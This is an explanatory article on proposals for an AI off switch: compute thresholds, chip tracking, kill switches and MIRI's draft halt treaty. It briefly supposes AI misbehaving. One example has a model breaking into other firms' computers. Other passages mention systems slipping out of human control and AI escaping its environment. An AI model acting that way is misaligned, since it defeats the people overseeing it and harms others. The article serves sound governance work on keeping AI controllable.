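# Proposals for an AI off switch: how governments and developers could prepare to halt frontier AI

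## What does it mean to be ready to halt frontier AI?

An AI off switch is the technical, legal and institutional means to halt the development of frontier AI on demand. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, together with the work of making stronger ones. No such off switch exists. Since 2023, researchers, campaign groups, think tanks and lawmakers have published plans for building all or part of one before anybody decides to use it. Many of these plans address a similar scenario, in which a government concludes that AI has become too dangerous to develop further, perhaps because systems are slipping out of human control or could help terrorists make biological weapons, but has no practical way to stop the work. Halt readiness is the extent to which the means to carry out a halt and verify compliance exist before a government reaches that conclusion.

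### How companies train, run and copy a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of many simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that record those strengths are the model's weights, and training sets them. A developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the first and most computationally intensive stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, such as graphics processing units (GPUs). The report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

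Inference is the use of a finished model, as when someone types a question and the model computes an answer. One answer takes far less processing than a training run, but a company with millions of users also needs large data centres for inference.

According to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), the weights of the top openly published models take up around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train can run on just a few, so a stolen copy is easier to hide than a training run. Once a developer publishes weights, nobody can recall them. Even a developer that keeps them private ends up with many copies, because ordinary training spreads the weights over many chips and saves checkpoints. Barnett calls verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. A halt is therefore much easier to impose before a dangerous model exists than after,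 which is why plans for one concentrate on training.

### Why most plans act on compute

Compute is the processing power that training and inference use. It is measured in two units that are easy to confuse. FLOP counts the arithmetic operations in a whole job, and FLOP/s is the number a machine performs each second. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, used both units. It required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any cluster of chips capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that limit, running at full speed, would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the reporting limit for models. Real clusters never run at full speed, so it would take longer. A limit of this kind is called a compute threshold, and many plans for a halt consist largely of a threshold and the means to enforce it.

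In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) give four reasons for acting on compute rather than on the other ingredients of AI. Large-scale compute is detectable, because it requires thousands of chips in one place, drawing a great deal of electricity. The biggest AI data centre running in November 2026, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, could draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026); the city of San Diego averages about 800. Compute is also excludable, because a supplier can refuse to hand over a chip, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share. It is quantifiable, so a law can set a limit on it. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated, with a few firms dominating chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines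 that fabrication depends on.

Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But these owners only partly overlap with the leading developers. OpenAI was using perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's supply at that point, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. An order addressed only to those developers would probably have left most of the world's AI compute available to others, so a halt has to cover the cloud companies too.

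Compute has weaknesses as a lever. Sastry and colleagues note that training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, that some narrow models might be dangerous with very little of it, and that careless controls threaten privacy and concentrate power. The most serious weakness for a long halt is that developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After two years, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need a ninth of that by the low estimate and a 3,600th by the high one. That range is too wide to predict how long a fixed threshold would hold, and Barnett accepts that restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need some limits on research as well as on chips.

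### The capacity to halt and the decision to halt

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, Barnett and Scher (2025) call the means of halting frontier AI an "Off Switch". If governments used it, the result would be a "Halt", a coordinated global moratorium on frontier development and deployment that could last decades. Barnett and Scher want a halt because they expect AI much smarter than people, built with anything like present methods, to cause human extinction. They acknowledge that the political will is missing, and mainly ask governments to preserve the option.

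Being ready to halt frontier AI is easily confused with halting it. MIRI's Malo Bourgon told a Canadian parliamentary committee that "branding is hard" and explained that building an off switch does not mean shutting down all AI development (openparliament.ca). An earlier plan, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), proposed a worldwide cap on training compute. It added that if governments could not impose the cap at once, they should at least build the institutions and infrastructure to impose it later.

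MIRI argues that people who disagree about whether to halt frontier AI can still agree on building the capacity to do it. Its *Summary* (2026) calls it uncontroversial that humanity should be able to stop a potentially catastrophic technology if it wanted to. Someone who thinks runaway superintelligence is a fantasy may still worry about terrorists or a hostile state, and the ability to see who is training what, and to intervene, helps with those problems too. MIRI adds that the infrastructure could take years to build, and that nobody can count on a small disaster coming first as a warning.

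This is a reasonable case for insurance, but "uncontroversial" goes too far. Unlike a fire extinguisher, the off switch would impose burdens before it was used, since Barnett wants governments to track AI chips, discourage their sale to small buyers and consider requiring location devices that owners cannot turn off. Someone who is sure that no halt will ever be needed would see much of this as a burden with no benefit. A government might also misuse the power. Barnett and Scher concede some risk of authoritarian abuse, and they rate the danger of a bad political lock-in as medium even on their favoured path. People who agree that the capacity would be useful could still disagree about whether it justifies these burdens and risks.

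Readiness also comes in degrees. Barnett and Scher ask what a minimal off switch would look like, for instance one that worked only inside the United States, and whether a president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow could do it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) assesses each component technology and finds that some face no technical obstacle while others lack a working prototype.

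### Stopping one system, slowing the frontier, stopping the frontier

Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* recounts that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly backed the call. By the following Monday, Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, had suggested mandatory kill switches. A kill switch is meant to stop a system that is already misbehaving, which a slowdown would not do, and it would not slow frontier development. News coverage nevertheless treated the two proposals as one conversation.

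A kill switch acts on one running system. *AI Kill Switches* (2026), by Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines it as a way to rapidly interrupt a system's operation or restrict activities that contribute to a harmful incident, and compares it to the automatic shutdowns in refineries and chemical plants. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require developers to keep kill switches ready. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order in September 2026 to advance a kill switch.

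The name is misleading even for this narrower job. Axios, in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, notes that a strong system runs across many machines, so there is no single plug to pull. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that stopping is as much a legal and institutional practice as a mechanical act, because someone must have the authority to order the stop and someone else must have a way to contest it. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complains that lawmakers have not made clear what their switches would shut off. The difficulty of stopping a system also depends on where it is running. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, told Hall that a local cutoff is probably trivial because "you literally unplug a cable". Doing the same across the world would be almost impossible.

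Slowing the frontier, or pacing, delays new models without shutting anything off. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as controlling when a country, or a group of countries, gets AI above a set level of capability. Their group, the AI Futures Project, had already set out an international version in *AI 2040: Plan A*. In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies asked for the tools to do it. The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield proposed another way to slow development in her talk *Building an Off Switch for AI*: a national registry of models and a law against buying or selling any model not on it. Removing a model from the registry would cut its developer's revenue and reduce the incentive to invest in a successor. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues,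 relies on states holding back because rivals threaten to sabotage their projects.

A halt means that nobody in any country trains stronger frontier models. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Miotti and colleagues, proposes banning superintelligence for two decades. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes limiting compute to prevent autonomous general-purpose AI smarter than people. MIRI's draft treaty, presented in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, is designed to stop dangerous advances while leaving today's applications in use.

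Barnett argues that pacing and halting need largely the same infrastructure, because a government that wants to be sure of either must know who is training what on which chips. The overlap is smaller for governments that accept looser methods, such as legal liability, and can disappear with kill switches.

Suppose a company finds its newest model breaking into other firms' computers, and stops the break-ins by cutting power to the data centre where the model is running. The weights are still on a disk. A terabyte takes a little over two hours to copy at one gigabit per second, and anyone with a copy and a few suitable GPUs can then start the model again. Meanwhile, a competitor in another country continues training a stronger model on 100,000 GPUs. The first company's kill switch doesn't reveal where those GPUs are or give anyone the power to stop them. Conversely, a worldwide ban on large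 training runs would not have ended the break-ins, because it would leave finished models running.

Some tools might serve more than one purpose. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed chips that work only while they hold a valid authorisation. Withholding that authorisation could stop a single system or, if enough countries took part, a whole class of training runs. According to Axios, CNAS says countries would have to coordinate to get the mechanism into all cutting-edge AI chips.

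### The main proposals, 2023 to 2026

| Date | Proposal | Author | Type of body | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2023 | *Taking control* | Miotti | Campaign group and AI company | Stop the frontier; stop one system |
| Late 2023 | National model registry | Hadfield, *Building an Off Switch for AI* | Academic | Slow the frontier |
| 2024 | Licensed AI chips | CNAS | Think tank | Stop one system or the frontier |
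| 2024 | *A Narrow Path* | Miotti and colleagues | Campaign group | Stop the frontier |
| 2025 | *Keep the Future Human* | Aguirre | Nonprofit | Stop the frontier |
| 2025 | *Superintelligence Strategy* | Hendrycks and colleagues | Researcher and technology executives | Slow the frontier |
| May 2025 | *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* | Barnett and Scher | Research nonprofit (MIRI) | Stop the frontier; stop one system |
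| July 2025 | *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* | Barnett and colleagues | Research nonprofit (MIRI) | Stop the frontier |
| 2025 | Draft international agreement | Scher and colleagues | Research nonprofit (MIRI) | Stop the frontier |
| Mid-2026 | AI Kill Switch Act | Members of both US parties | National legislature | Stop one system |
| Mid-2026 | *AI 2040: Plan A* | AI Futures Project | Forecasting nonprofit | Slow the frontier |
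| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Over 1,000 employees | Staff of AI companies | Slow the frontier |
| Aug 2026 | *How to pace the US frontier* | Lifland and colleagues | Forecasting nonprofit | Slow the frontier |
| Aug 2026 | *The Closing Window* | Barnett | Research nonprofit (MIRI) | Stop the frontier |
| Sept 2026 | Call for slower progress | Amodei | AI company | Slow the frontier |
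| Sept 2026 | California executive order | Newsom | State government | Stop one system |
| Nov 2026 | *AI Kill Switches* | Feldgoise and colleagues | University think tank (CSET) | Stop one system |

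## What would the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have governments build?

MIRI's technical governance team has published the most detailed set of plans for an off switch. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, from May 2025, argues that a halt is better than the alternatives. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, from July 2025, lists the tools a halt would need. A draft international agreement, published that November, puts many of those tools into treaty language. The team's limits are much stricter than other people's because it fears human extinction.

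### Four responses to advanced AI

Barnett and Scher compare four ways governments might respond as AI becomes more capable. Under Light-Touch, companies keep developing AI with little interference, much as they did in 2025. In a US National Project, the American government takes charge and races to build superintelligence first, hoping to use it to control AI development everywhere. Threat of Sabotage is a standoff between great powers, much like the one in Hendrycks's *Superintelligence Strategy*. They favour the fourth scenario, an off switch followed at some point by a halt. They rate each scenario's risk of four kinds of catastrophe, including "bad lock-in", which means a lasting and harmful political order such as a worldwide dictatorship.

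| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher mainly object that Light-Touch cannot last. They expect foreign states to steal model weights before companies learn to protect them, and they doubt that any government will leave private firms in charge of systems that can help design weapons. For the National Project to work, the United States would have to keep its lead, avoid sabotage and war, stay in control of AI that is speeding up its own development, and then turn a technical advantage into lasting dominance without a power grab at home. They also think nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the goals its developers intend,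 so it would matter little which country won the race.

Threat of Sabotage requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep weights away from terrorists, yet open enough for rival governments to watch and disrupt them. Each side must also be able to act before the other gains a decisive lead. Countries that let each other see this much would already have much of what an off switch requires.

The ratings make the halt look somewhat better than it should, because they assume that countries have already agreed to it and are enforcing it. The difficulty of getting there appears only in a separate list of drawbacks. A halt that a major power was secretly breaking would deserve much worse ratings for war and loss of control. Barnett and Scher do list political and technical feasibility among the assumptions that would change their plans if wrong, along with the difficulty of alignment (giving AI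 the intended goals). Someone who thinks alignment is fairly tractable would lower the loss-of-control rating for the National Project, and the case for a halt would be much weaker.

They find some precedent in the treaty against biological weapons and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They admit the comparison is imperfect, because AI is likely to be extremely useful, economically and militarily, right up to the point where it has to be halted.

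A halt could have up to three stages. Governments would first deal with any dangerous system already loose, then pause for months to years, and then begin the full moratorium. The United States could begin the pause alone, but Scher and colleagues estimate that this would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years.

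### Thirty-five measures and their readiness

Barnett and colleagues break the technical work into 35 measures in six groups:

- **Chip location** means finding AI chips and keeping track of them, for instance through sales records and inspections.
- **Chip manufacturing** covers the factories, or fabs. Governments could inspect them, control their equipment or close them.
- **Compute monitoring** concerns what the chips are doing. It includes setting compute thresholds and limiting the connections between chips.
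- **Non-compute monitoring** covers developers and their models, through mandatory reports, outside tests, whistleblowers and espionage.
- **Limiting proliferation** means keeping weights and important techniques from spreading.
- **Research** measures include tracking key researchers and banning some lines of work.

Which of these a government needs depends on what it has to stop. Barnett and colleagues distinguish the capacity to restrict training, which prevents new dangerous models, from the capacity to restrict inference, which prevents the use of existing ones. The capacity to restrict post-training is an intermediate case. Post-training is further training of a finished model, which can add skills or make the model more willing to help with harmful requests.

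Each measure also gets a grade for technological readiness. High means no technological hurdle stands in the way, Medium means putting the measure into practice would take significant effort, and Low means no working prototype exists and important aspects remain undefined. Fifteen measures are graded High, twelve Medium and eight Low. A selection follows.

| Group | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
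| Chip location | Tracking shipments; periodic data centre inspections | Moving compute into declared data centres | Tracking location through chip hardware |
| Chip manufacturing | Detecting new fabs; verifiably shutting fabs down | Controlling equipment and materials | Checking that new chips contain the required hardware-enabled mechanisms |
| Compute monitoring | Setting compute thresholds; restricting use at the data centre | Setting capability thresholds; inference-only hardware | Restricting use through chip hardware or software; controlling consumer computers |
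| Non-compute monitoring | Mandatory capability reports; whistleblowers | Auditors inside companies | Automated auditors |
| Limiting proliferation | Limiting open release of models | Securing model weights | Models that run only on particular hardware |
| Research | Tracking key researchers | Defining and banning dangerous research | None |

The grades concern only technology. Shutting down fabs gets a High although it would devastate an industry, and so does tracking researchers, which many people would find intolerable.

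Several of the measures rated Low would make a halt more precise and less intrusive. Hardware-enabled mechanisms could let owners keep using their chips without inspectors in the building, and automated auditors could catch violations without people reading a company's secrets. These tools are much less developed than the cruder ones rated High. A government limited to the High column could still stop a great deal, but it would have to rely on sales ledgers, inspectors and power switches.

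Barnett and colleagues call the grades preliminary and don't argue for each one separately. On its website, the team describes the ideas in this workshop paper as "relatively nascent" and as a starting point for future work. The broad pattern seems more trustworthy than any single grade. The team applies the catalogue to five plans, including *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, and finds that every plan needs substantial control over compute and most rely on measures with low readiness.

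### Waking up late, or closing the chip factories

Two of those five plans are new. One, the Last-minute Wake-up, is for a world in which leaders do little until AI is very advanced and has already caused substantial harm. Governments would first deal with the emergency (an appendix suggests some measures) and then start monitoring compute worldwide. Approved work could continue if good verification methods existed by then; otherwise, governments might have to switch the chips off. They would also strictly limit training, ban research that makes it more efficient, and restrict the release of the most capable models.

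This is a plausible forecast of how politicians behave, but as a plan it would require the most from governments when they have the fewest options. A dangerous model would already exist, so they might need to control inference and post-training as well as training. If capable models had spread widely, they might also need to control personal computers, which Barnett and colleagues rate Low. They also warn that regulating dangerous AI after its release would be much more invasive and might not be possible at all.

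Leaders would also have to learn the right lesson from the emergency. Barnett and Scher observe that evidence of AI risk that convinces some people doesn't convince others, and they worry that the response would be a superficial fix instead of lasting change. Even the crudest version of the plan, switching everything off, fails if nobody knows where the chips are, so the plan depends on someone having recognized the risk before the emergency.

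Under the Chip Production Moratorium, countries would stop making new AI chips. The proposal is based on the possibility that the hardware needed for dangerous AI has not yet been built. In mid-2025 Barnett and colleagues cited forecasts that the world's AI compute would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. Most of that growth has to come from a few dozen advanced fabs, which are expensive, fragile and hard to hide. Rivals could check from outside that production had stopped, by monitoring satellite images and electricity use, without knowing what existing chips were computing.

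That is an advantage, because checking what chips are doing is one of the hardest parts of other plans. But Barnett and colleagues also suggest that controls on existing chips and on algorithmic research would help but may not be necessary to delay dangerous AI by decades. This is hard to reconcile with the team's own figures. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold saving in compute each year from better methods, the low end of the range that Barnett gives. At that rate, developers who lost a tenfold increase in chips over two years would still gain about ninefold from better methods, and over ten years the gain would be about 59,000-fold.

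Progress might slow if researchers had no new chips for experiments, but Barnett and Scher list that as an open question. The existing stock would also shrink. Scher and colleagues say AI chips typically last only a few years, though owners who couldn't replace them would presumably run them longer. A moratorium alone could plausibly cause a delay of years, but a delay of decades would probably require the research limits too.

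The moratorium also gets weaker the longer governments wait, because it leaves existing chips in place and more are made each year. Barnett and colleagues say one country could impose the moratorium alone as a last resort, but they don't explain how. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, so a government acting alone would have to stop production in another country.

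### The draft agreement's limits on training

The draft agreement allows chip production to continue under supervision. Scher and colleagues considered banning new chips and destroying old ones, which might force a country that broke the agreement to spend a decade or more rebuilding. They judged verification feasible enough that these measures were not clearly worth the lost benefits.

The institute's draft agreement has fifteen articles. The United States and China would sign first, and other countries would join later. A related version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It is offered as an illustration and says that it was written by people who are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

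The agreement would ban anyone from developing artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system against that definition, so in practice the agreement limits computation. It measures computing capacity in units of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
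| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance; US and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve; only techniques on an approved list |
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Gathering chips with more than 16 H100s' capacity | Only in declared facilities under monitoring |

Exceptions are possible for areas such as medical technology, self-driving cars and safety testing. Any further training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training. The weights of many such models are public, so governments cannot stop people from using them, but can prevent large modifications.

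The ban would start at a hundredth of the training compute that the 2023 US executive order only required developers to report. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train, so nobody could train a new model on that scale. Between 50 and 100 existing models already exceeded the limit by mid-2025, but people could keep using them. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict a model's abilities before it is trained, and because they wanted to leave some room for improvements in method.

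The limit on chips follows from the limits on training. Sixteen H100s, the largest private cluster permitted, perform about 1.6×10^16 operations per second when running in a fast number format at half their theoretical speed. At that rate, they would reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and the ban at 10^24 FLOP in two years. The rule would affect few hobbyists, because sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

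Progress in algorithms undermines this arrangement. After two years at the threefold rate, the same sixteen chips could do in about 81 days what takes them two years today, without breaking the training limit.

Two later documents keep the draft's training ban at 10^24 FLOP and its chip limit at sixteen H100s. The 2026 conference paper by Scher and colleagues concentrates on answering objections, and MIRI's May 2026 summary condenses the articles and describes a path to adoption. If training efficiency triples each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP in November 2026 would match a run of about 3×10^24 FLOP with the methods available when the draft came out. That is about as much compute as DeepSeek-V3's training used, so most of the original margin may have gone. The agreement would let an international body lower the limits, but no such body exists.

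### Finding the chips and checking their use

Every cluster above the chip limit would have to operate in a facility that inspectors could access. Governments would not need to take ownership. Large data centres could mostly stay where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Larger clusters are easier to find. Intelligence agencies can probably locate data centres with around 10,000 H100s, which have a large footprint, visible electrical equipment and a heat signature. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether agencies could find clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be difficult. One H100 draws about 700 watts, roughly the average consumption of an American home, so a cluster just over the limit uses about as much power as seventeen houses. Satellites will not pick that out,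 so governments would have to rely on mandatory reporting, sales records, informants and police work. Smuggling also complicates the search. The team estimates that between 100,000 and a million H100s have probably reached China illegally.

The draft is inconsistent about how long the search would take. Its fifth article gives countries 120 days to find, list and consolidate every cluster above the limit. An appendix has a more cautious timetable:

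| Time after the agreement takes effect | Clusters under monitoring |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | Above 10,000 H100s |
| Day 10 | Above 1,000 |
| Day 100 | Above 100 |
| Year 2 | Above 16 |

By the appendix's estimate, many countries would miss the legal deadline despite acting in good faith, and others could hide deliberate cheating among those failures. Scher and colleagues mention staggered deadlines as an alternative, and something like that looks necessary. Missing the deadline matters less than it might seem for the total amount of compute, because most AI chips are in relatively few large facilities.

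Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to check how they are being used. With the algorithms of 2025, large-scale training required chips to exchange data much faster than inference did. Connecting machines with slow cables could therefore prevent a data centre from training new models while still letting it run existing ones. Inspectors could also use tamper-proof cameras, measure power use, and rerun a sample of declared jobs to check that the results match. If none of this gives enough assurance, the owner must switch the chips off. Chips with built-in controls might eventually replace some inspectors, but the team expects robust ones to take two to five years to develop.

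Telling harmless inference from dangerous inference is harder, a difficulty Scher (2025) acknowledged in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk that outlined the treaty. The draft mostly avoids the problem by assuming that existing models cannot contribute much to building superintelligence, a judgement made in August 2025. The AI Futures Project estimated in its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November 2026 that AI was already speeding up research at one lab. If finished models can do the forbidden research themselves, slow cables will not help, and inspectors will need to look at what those models are working on.

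Monitoring of new chips would start at the fab, and any fab that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making them. Sales to countries outside the agreement would be denied by default. The signatories could also cap annual production, so that no country could stockpile chips and then leave the agreement.

### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They argue for it here partly because of the steady threefold trend and partly because progress can jump suddenly. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A completely different approach to AI might need so little compute that chip controls would barely restrict it.

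The agreement would therefore restrict research on more efficient training of general-purpose AI, on training across scattered machines, and on better AI chips and ways to make them. An international office would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must ban. A ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing on the topic. Applied work such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis would stay legal as long as it did not advance general capabilities.

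Each country would have an agency to enforce these rules. International checks could include interviews with researchers, records of where they work, and auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because few enough people are involved. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge.

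Tracking the small group would probably slow today's frontier development, which needs large teams and many chips. It would do much less against a handful of people trying something new on ordinary computers, and Scher and colleagues recognise that such a project could escape notice. This tracking is the least secure part of the agreement, even though the chip limits depend on it most over time.

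It would also face a legal problem in the United States. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. Courts have not settled whether that rule violates the constitutional protection of free speech, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided the question. Extending the idea to a large part of computer science would invite the same challenge again.

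### Who would run the agreement

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would track chips, review training runs, test models and maintain the rules on research. Its director-general could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. The United States and China could each veto a decision of the Technical Body.

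The consensus rule would make the agreement hardest to enforce against China and the United States, the two governments it depends on. A country that suspects a secret data centre in another can ask for a challenge inspection, and the host must grant access within 24 hours of the Council's call. But the Council has to approve the inspection by consensus, so either government could block an inspection on its own territory. The same rule seems to apply to a finding that a country has broken the agreement.

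To compensate, Scher and colleagues would have both countries run their own intelligence efforts and receive everything the Technical Body learns. Whistleblowers would also get legal protection and offers of asylum. If a country found credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence, it could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks or military strikes on the facilities. The Council would review whether any such action was necessary and proportionate.

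Enforcement between the two leading powers therefore rests on something close to the Threat of Sabotage, which Barnett and Scher rate as carrying a high risk of war. The draft includes rules meant to make such attacks less dangerous. An attacker must publicly explain its purpose, strike only the relevant facilities and stop once the threat has ended, and the other signatories promise not to retaliate. Those rules might restrain a strike against a small country, but it is much less clear that they would restrain the response to a strike on American or Chinese soil.

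The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had built a record of success over several years and strong controls on misuse and proliferation were in place. A country could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. The team cites the example of North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions.

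### What has to exist before the agreement takes effect

The timetable for finding chips gives governments one day to start monitoring the largest clusters and ten days for those above 1,000 H100s. No government could do that without preparation, so Scher and colleagues expect national authorities to already know where these clusters are. Intelligence agencies would also need their own estimates of other countries' chips, since neither the United States nor China would accept the other's declaration without checking it.

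Governments need to prepare buildings for relocated chips, obtain cameras and bandwidth limiters to install there, and train inspectors. AI companies could install the equipment early, so that inspectors would only have to check it. Scher and colleagues leave some details to annexes that still have to be written, including the definition of an AI chip and the methods for monitoring fabs and training runs.

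Other parts can come later. The Executive Council and the Technical Body would begin with the agreement, and countries could create their research agencies under it. Advanced hardware-enabled mechanisms can also wait, provided that governments accept on-site inspectors and keep unverifiable chips switched off.

Scher and colleagues recommend that governments begin tracking chips, pay for trial verification projects and set up hotlines between American and Chinese officials before a treaty. They also sketch a hypothetical, gradual route to the agreement. The two countries would begin with a joint pledge not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then exchange confidential information about their most important systems and give notice of large training runs. They would negotiate limits and test methods for checking chip use only after those steps. MIRI describes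 a similar route in its 2026 summary and doesn't expect countries to go straight to the full agreement.

The gradual route is closer to how arms control has usually developed, but it is slow. Scher and colleagues argue elsewhere that delay makes the task harder because more chips spread to more places, secret state facilities become more likely, and models may appear that are dangerous to run at all. If governments take this route, they have to start tracking chips at the outset, while they can still find most of the hardware.

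## What do campaign groups and their allies ask for?

Campaign groups want to move faster than MIRI's gradual route, which starts by tracking chips and leaves the ban until governments have tested ways to check compliance. In *A Narrow Path* (2024), the campaign group ControlAI calls for measures that would stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute proposes hard limits on the computation behind any AI model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would block training runs above a set size.

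Only ControlAI put its plan forward as an organisation. Aguirre (2025, *Acknowledgements*) describes the essay as personal opinion, though compatible with the institute's official position. The Pause Button has eight authors, including Joep Meindertsma of the campaign group PauseAI. But six of the others were independent researchers, and the project came out of a research programme called AI Safety Camp.

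### What each plan would ban

The plan in *A Narrow Path* has three phases. In the first, "Safety", each country passes the laws and sets up the institutions for the 20-year ban. The second, "Stability", adds international bodies, so that rivalry between states or a rogue project doesn't undo the national rules. In the third, "Flourishing", scientists use the time to learn how to measure intelligence and how to build powerful AI that people can control.

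A brief for American lawmakers, ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, applies the same approach to one country. Congress would turn the US AI Safety Institute into an independent regulator, which could ban four things even in models below its compute thresholds:

- AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks.
- "Unbounded" AI, for which nobody can make a robust safety case. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system will not cause unacceptable harm.
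- AI that escapes its designated environment or gets into outside networks.
- AI that improves or develops other AI.

ControlAI has an American brief and a similar one for other governments. Read literally, the American brief's rule on unbounded AI permits only systems for which nobody can make a safety case, which is evidently the opposite of what ControlAI means. Better drafting would fix that, but a regulator would still have to decide which capabilities the safety case must cover and how much evidence is enough.

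The ban on AI that improves AI drew criticism as soon as ControlAI announced *A Narrow Path* online. One reader suspected that it would be either too unpopular to adopt or too weak to be useful. ControlAI replied that the ban covers only "found systems", meaning those produced by mathematical optimisation, and not software that people write themselves. But training a neural network is mathematical optimisation, so the definition seems to cover ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system, as someone pointed out in another comment. The ban would probably be more disruptive now than in 2024. If AI is already speeding up research at one lab, as the AI Futures Project estimated in November 2026, the ban would interrupt ongoing work.

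*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, proposes that governments prohibit AI that exceeds either of two computing limits, mainly to prevent a runaway advance to superintelligence. The total computation used to train a model and produce its output could not exceed 10^27 FLOP, and the model could not run faster than 10^20 FLOP/s. Governments would manage powerful general-purpose AI below those limits through liability and licensing.

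ControlAI's bans target dangerous capabilities directly, but a regulator can enforce them only if it can tell what a model is able to do, preferably before anyone trains it. Aguirre's compute limits are easy to check but only loosely related to danger. Aguirre admits this, calling compute a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Al Ramiah and colleagues also choose compute, because tests of a model can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. A ban seems to need both capability rules and a compute limit, so that the limit catches models that the tests would misjudge. ControlAI proposes something similar, adding licences based on compute to its list of forbidden capabilities.

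### Where the compute limits would fall

ControlAI's regulator would issue three kinds of licence. A developer would need a training licence for any model above 10^25 FLOP, and a cloud company or data centre would need a compute licence to operate above 10^17 FLOP/s. Anyone building a product on a licensed model would need an application licence and have to declare the product's purpose and sector. ControlAI includes the application licence to stop a company from developing a dangerous general-purpose model and seeking approval for one narrow use. Applications that closely resemble existing ones would get automatic approval.

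| Plan | Report or approval | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | Training above 10^22 FLOP | Training above 10^24 FLOP |
| ControlAI's US brief | Training above 10^25 FLOP; data centres above 10^17 FLOP/s | Set by capability |
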